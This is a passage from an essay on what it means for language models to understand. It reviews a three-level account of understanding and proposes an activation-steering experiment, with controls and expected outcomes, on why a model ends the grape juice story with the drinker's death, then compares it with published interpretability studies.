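- It understands the state of the world if it connects such concepts into facts and keeps up with changes, as the box texts require.
- It understands a principle if it replaces a collection of memorised facts with a mechanism that produces them.

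On this account, a model can understand some things at one level and not at another. CodeLlama has the concept of a pill but often fails to track which pill somebody removed. Claude's addition is a mixed case, because Claude relies on a memorised table of digits but applies it to sums nobody has written down.

Beckmann and Queloz concede that models, unlike people, use many different mechanisms in parallel. A critic could object that understanding a principle is supposed to unify otherwise separate facts, so if a model keeps its shortcuts after learning the principle, its knowledge is less unified than the account suggests. This seems a fair criticism of the third level. But people also keep shortcuts, and someone who has memorized that 6 + 9 = 15 can still understand addition.

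Bender and Koller would object to the whole approach, since all these mechanisms only turn text into other text. The three levels are still useful for the narrower purpose of defining what to look for inside a model, which a given model might lack.

### Looking inside the grape juice story

An experiment using these methods could show why a model writes that the grape juice drinker dies. Only OpenAI could run it on the GPT-3 of 2020, but anyone could run it on an open base model that ends the story the same way. An instruction-tuned model would be a worse choice because any safety concern found in its activations might be about the user rather than the character. Gurnee and colleagues found that further training makes such concerns appear while the model is still reading a user's message.

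The experiment has four steps:

1. Write several hundred short stories in which someone swallows something, half of them harmful and half harmless, without using bleach or grape juice. Include pairs in which the same food is harmful to one person and safe for another, so that alarming words alone don't separate the two halves.
2. Subtract the average activations for the harmless stories from those for the harmful ones. Call the difference v, and check on new stories that it separates harm from safety.
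3. Give the model the bleach and grape juice stories, each with and without the cold and the sniffing. Where the prompt ends, compute the harm reading s = v · h.
4. Change the grape juice reading to the bleach reading and the other way round, and sample 200 endings for each version.

The edit in the last step is

h′ = h + (s_target − s) v / |v|²

which sets the reading to s_target and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. With 200 endings per version, the difference between two shares has a standard error of at most

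√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 0.05

so a fall in deaths and illnesses from 60% to 40% would be hard to put down to chance. The results would point to different explanations:

| Harm reading for grape juice | Effect of lowering it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High only with the cold and the sniffing | The drinker survives | The model took the hints to mean poison |
| High with or without them | The drinker survives | The model treats the added juice itself as dangerous |
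| Low, though high for bleach | The drinker still dies | The model separates juice from poison, but something else, such as the genre, determines the ending |
| The same as for bleach | No change | The ending doesn't depend on this representation of harm |

The first and third results would support the people who said that GPT-3 was telling a story. The second would support Marcus and Davis's view that it lacked common sense about drinks. The last would be consistent with their stronger claim about word correlations, but the edit could also have failed because v was the wrong direction.

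Two controls are necessary. First, an edit of the same size in a random direction should have little effect on the endings. Second, the story should include another person who watches but doesn't drink. If raising the harm reading makes the onlooker ill too, then v only makes the text gloomier and doesn't represent the drink's effect on the drinker.

Two published experiments closely resemble this one. Li and colleagues changed whether a beaker was empty, and the later instructions changed to match, but nobody in their texts drinks from the beakers.

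The other is a medical case from Lindsey and colleagues. They described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure and severe pain in her upper right abdomen, and asked Claude which other symptom to ask about. Claude answered visual disturbances, a sign of the dangerous condition preeclampsia. The prompt never named the condition, but features for it were active. When the researchers suppressed them, Claude suggested asking about decreased appetite instead, which fits another possible diagnosis. The model had represented an unnamed danger to a person in a text, and changing that representation changed what it wrote. But this was a single textbook case in an instruction-tuned model, with no matching prompt about a healthy patient to serve as a comparison, as the grape juice did.
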